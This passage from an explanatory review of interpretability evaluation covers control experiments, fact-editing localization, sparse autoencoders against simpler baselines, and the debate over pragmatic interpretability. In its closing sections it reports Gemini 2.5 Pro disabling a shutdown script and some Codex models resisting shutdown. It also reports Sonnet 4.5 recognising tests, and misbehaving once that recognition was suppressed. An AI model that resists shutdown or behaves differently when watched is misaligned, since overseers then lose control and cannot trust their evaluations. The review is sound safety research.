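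Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. They either reversed the human importance scores, so that the model learned to attend to the least relevant regions, or replaced the scores with random numbers. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions the model learned to use | HINT | SCR |
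|---|---|---|
| None specified | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant according to people | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant according to people | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, chosen once | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, chosen anew in each round of training | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The human guidance made no measurable difference. Both methods lowered accuracy on the training set, by eight to ten points with the right regions. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that the methods helped for this reason, because the model was forgetting which answers had been common. To check, they penalized a model for giving any answer a high score, right or wrong. The penalty used no information about images, and the model reached 48.9% accuracy when it was applied to just 1% of the training data.

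The human cues had some effect on which parts of the image the models used. The models trained on the right regions based their correct answers on relevant parts of the image more often than the others did, but still for only 30% (HINT) and 20% (SCR) of those answers. The intervention therefore slightly improved the basis for the models' answers, but the large improvement in the score came from something else.

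Shrestha and colleagues' result may not hold for better data. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, point out that the image descriptions these models receive are often inaccurate. If a person marks the region containing a dog but the model's description of that region doesn't mention it, correct guidance can hardly beat random guidance. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this in training and testing, grounding methods worked much better. Shrestha and colleagues' control therefore shows where the gains in their experiments came from, but it doesn't show that such guidance can never help.

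The control splits a repair's gain into two parts. If *Y* is the outcome that matters,

*Y*(right explanation) − *Y*(no repair) = [*Y*(wrong explanation) − *Y*(no repair)] + [*Y*(right explanation) − *Y*(wrong explanation)]

Only the last bracket measures how much the explanation's content contributed. For HINT with randomly chosen regions, the gain of 8.1 points splits into 8.0 and 0.1.

The wrong explanation must be comparable to the right one. For SHIFT, removing 55 random features from the circuit would be a poor control, since at least 43 of them would also be among the features people chose to remove. Features from outside the circuit barely affect the classifier, so SHIFT would outperform that control too easily. Removing the 12 features that people judged relevant would be more informative. If their judgments were right, accuracy on profession should fall sharply while the classifier's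 answers still reveal gender. Similarly, a random direction may be too weak a control for a steering vector because it may have little effect on the model, and a vector for another real concept is a stricter control.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Even if a repair based on one explanation works better than a repair based on a wrong one, that may not show that the first explanation is right. Researchers have tried to correct facts in language models by finding where the model stores a fact and changing the weights there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether knowing where a fact is stored helps with editing it.

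Researchers use Causal Tracing to look for where a model stores a fact. For a prompt such as "Paris is located in", they add noise to the model's representation of "Paris", which makes the right answer unlikely. They then restore the original signals in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Layers where it returns seem to hold the fact. The editing method ROME changes an early layer (layer 6 in the model GPT-J), a choice originally justified with the average Causal Tracing result over many facts.

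Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each with a false one, at nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it moved the probability of the new answer from its old value towards 1. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing had located there, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

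These percentages need careful interpretation. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer. When nearly every edit succeeds, no method of locating facts could predict much about which edits will succeed. But the high success rate makes a successful edit even weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. A researcher who changed a fact at layer 6 and concluded that layer 6 stored it would have had the same success at layer 13 or 21, and could have concluded the same about those layers.

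Tracing might still locate facts correctly, because a strong new signal written into one layer can override a fact stored in another. Hase and colleagues looked for forms of editing that match the tracing procedure more closely. One trains the model to give the true answer despite the noise. Tracing did predict how well this edit worked, but choosing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better. An edit can therefore confirm a fact's location only if the same edit works less well elsewhere.

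### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A repair based on an interpretation can work better than one based on a wrong explanation and still not be worth making, if a method that takes less effort also fixes the problem. Several teams have tested whether this is true of SAEs on practical tasks.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two versions of the language model Gemma. The *steering* test measured how well each method made the model include a concept in its answers. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the same three criteria as the steering experiment with 90 SAEs, and an answer that failed any criterion scored zero overall. The *detection* test measured how well each method recognised texts containing the concept, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

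| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (finetuning with small added matrices) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activity with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
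| Counting words in the text | – | 0.914 |

The concepts came from the labels of SAE features, but this may not have favoured SAEs, because the detection results show that those labels are often inaccurate. Detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers chose features by their behaviour on labelled examples rather than by their labels. Steering didn't improve, so the features that detected a concept better were no better at producing it. Simple word counts detected concepts about as well as the best SAE features, which suggests that many of the test texts contained words that revealed the concept.

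Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE features with the tags people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, a feature is labelled "baseball" if it fires often in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches per forum that also passed a test of influence on the output, and chose the steering strength separately for each. On several forums, the features steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting still worked better.

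That comparison somewhat favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark and didn't run it on their own labels, which were simpler. Prompting scored higher with the new labels too, and LoRA might have as well. Picking the best 50 matches also shows what the strongest features can do, whereas Wu and colleagues asked for particular concepts. Still, the result shows that bad labels caused much of the poor steering. Jørgensen and Hansen add that successful steering can reassure researchers that a label is true. It confirms what the feature does when it is forced to a high value, which may differ from its role in ordinary use. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

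For detection, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAEs under conditions that might favor them. If an SAE has already separated a model's activity into meaningful concepts, a classifier built on its features should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data. The researchers therefore varied the number of training examples, made one class rare, flipped some of the labels, and tested on texts unlike those in training. For the first two conditions, they measured whether adding SAE classifiers would help a practitioner who already had five standard kinds of classifier to choose from. The practitioner picks the classifier that does best on held-out data, so the test results can't influence the choice.

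With plenty of data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs gave no advantage with scarce data or rare classes either. Because held-out data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or texts are unfamiliar, the researchers compared SAE classifiers directly with ordinary logistic regression in those cases. The SAEs were no better with wrong labels and often worse on unfamiliar texts. Reading the features did help a little. On two tasks, keeping only the feature whose description looked most relevant raised performance on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052, on the same scale as the detection scores above.

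At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported similar results in 2025 for a safety task. They trained classifiers to recognise users who wanted help with something harmful, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A linear classifier on the model's activity was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data, and one using about 20 features could but did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear classifier given only the SAE's reconstruction of the activity also did worse, so the SAE apparently discarded information needed for the task.

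The SAE's features did help the team discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets, and the team cleaned the data before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear classifier might have learned the formatting, so the comparison slightly understates the SAE's contribution. The team thinks it could have found the problem another way, given more time.

Smith and colleagues gave more weight to the shortage of clear successes than to any single failure, since nobody knows which tasks suit SAEs best. They argue that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they beat simple methods. The team made SAE research a lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. This position fits the evidence better than a general verdict against SAEs, because most of these comparisons supplied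 the concept in advance, and simple methods do well when someone already knows what to look for.

### The dispute over pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. The team now advocates a pragmatic approach. Researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with a *proxy task* that they can carry out on current models. Success on the task should be evidence of progress toward the goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first and dropping a line of work if it shows no promise after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks.

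The team bases this partly on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activity, and found that these improvements were poor evidence of whether SAEs were useful. Its main example of the alternative is Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The DeepMind team notes that the direction might have contained something that causes misbehaviour, though it doubts this.

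In another case, the team asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused by conflicting instructions. When the team told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. The instruction is a quick and useful fix, but its success is weaker evidence for the explanation, because a firm instruction might also stop a model that resisted for another reason. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally when given the same instruction.

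A proxy task can be an engineering problem, an auditing game, or a prediction about the effect of an intervention. The team also warns against optimizing too heavily for any task. A lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie could do very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

Critics doubt that such warnings are enough. One argues that researchers who must justify each project by its expected impact will avoid the open-ended work that leads to the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years. On this view, researchers who pick tractable tasks give up on understanding intelligence well enough to solve the larger problem, and the next generation may not realise that anyone tried.

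According to the same critic, many researchers in the first decades of AI wanted to understand cognition. With the rise of deep learning, researchers put that goal aside to improve scores that were easier to measure. Interpretability research could follow the same path. Once a direction suppresses the unwanted behaviour, a team judged only by the task score has little reason to find out what the direction represents, and the direction may have a different effect in the next model.

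Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, and that partial methods can substantially reduce the risks from AI. The DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. They want some researchers to continue with it, but think too many already prefer it because it is more satisfying, though they admit this is hard to establish.

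Both sides can point to the experiments above. HINT and SCR raised a task score by eight or nine points while the interpretations contributed almost nothing, which is what the critics fear. The work on SAE reconstruction wasn't tied to a practical task, and the DeepMind team learned little from months of rising scores. A proxy task with a wrong-explanation control would meet part of the critics' objection, because the difference between the two results depends on what the researchers understood. It can't settle the argument about time. Losing to a simple baseline is a good reason not to use a method today, but nobody can measure how useful the method would be after ten more years of basic research.
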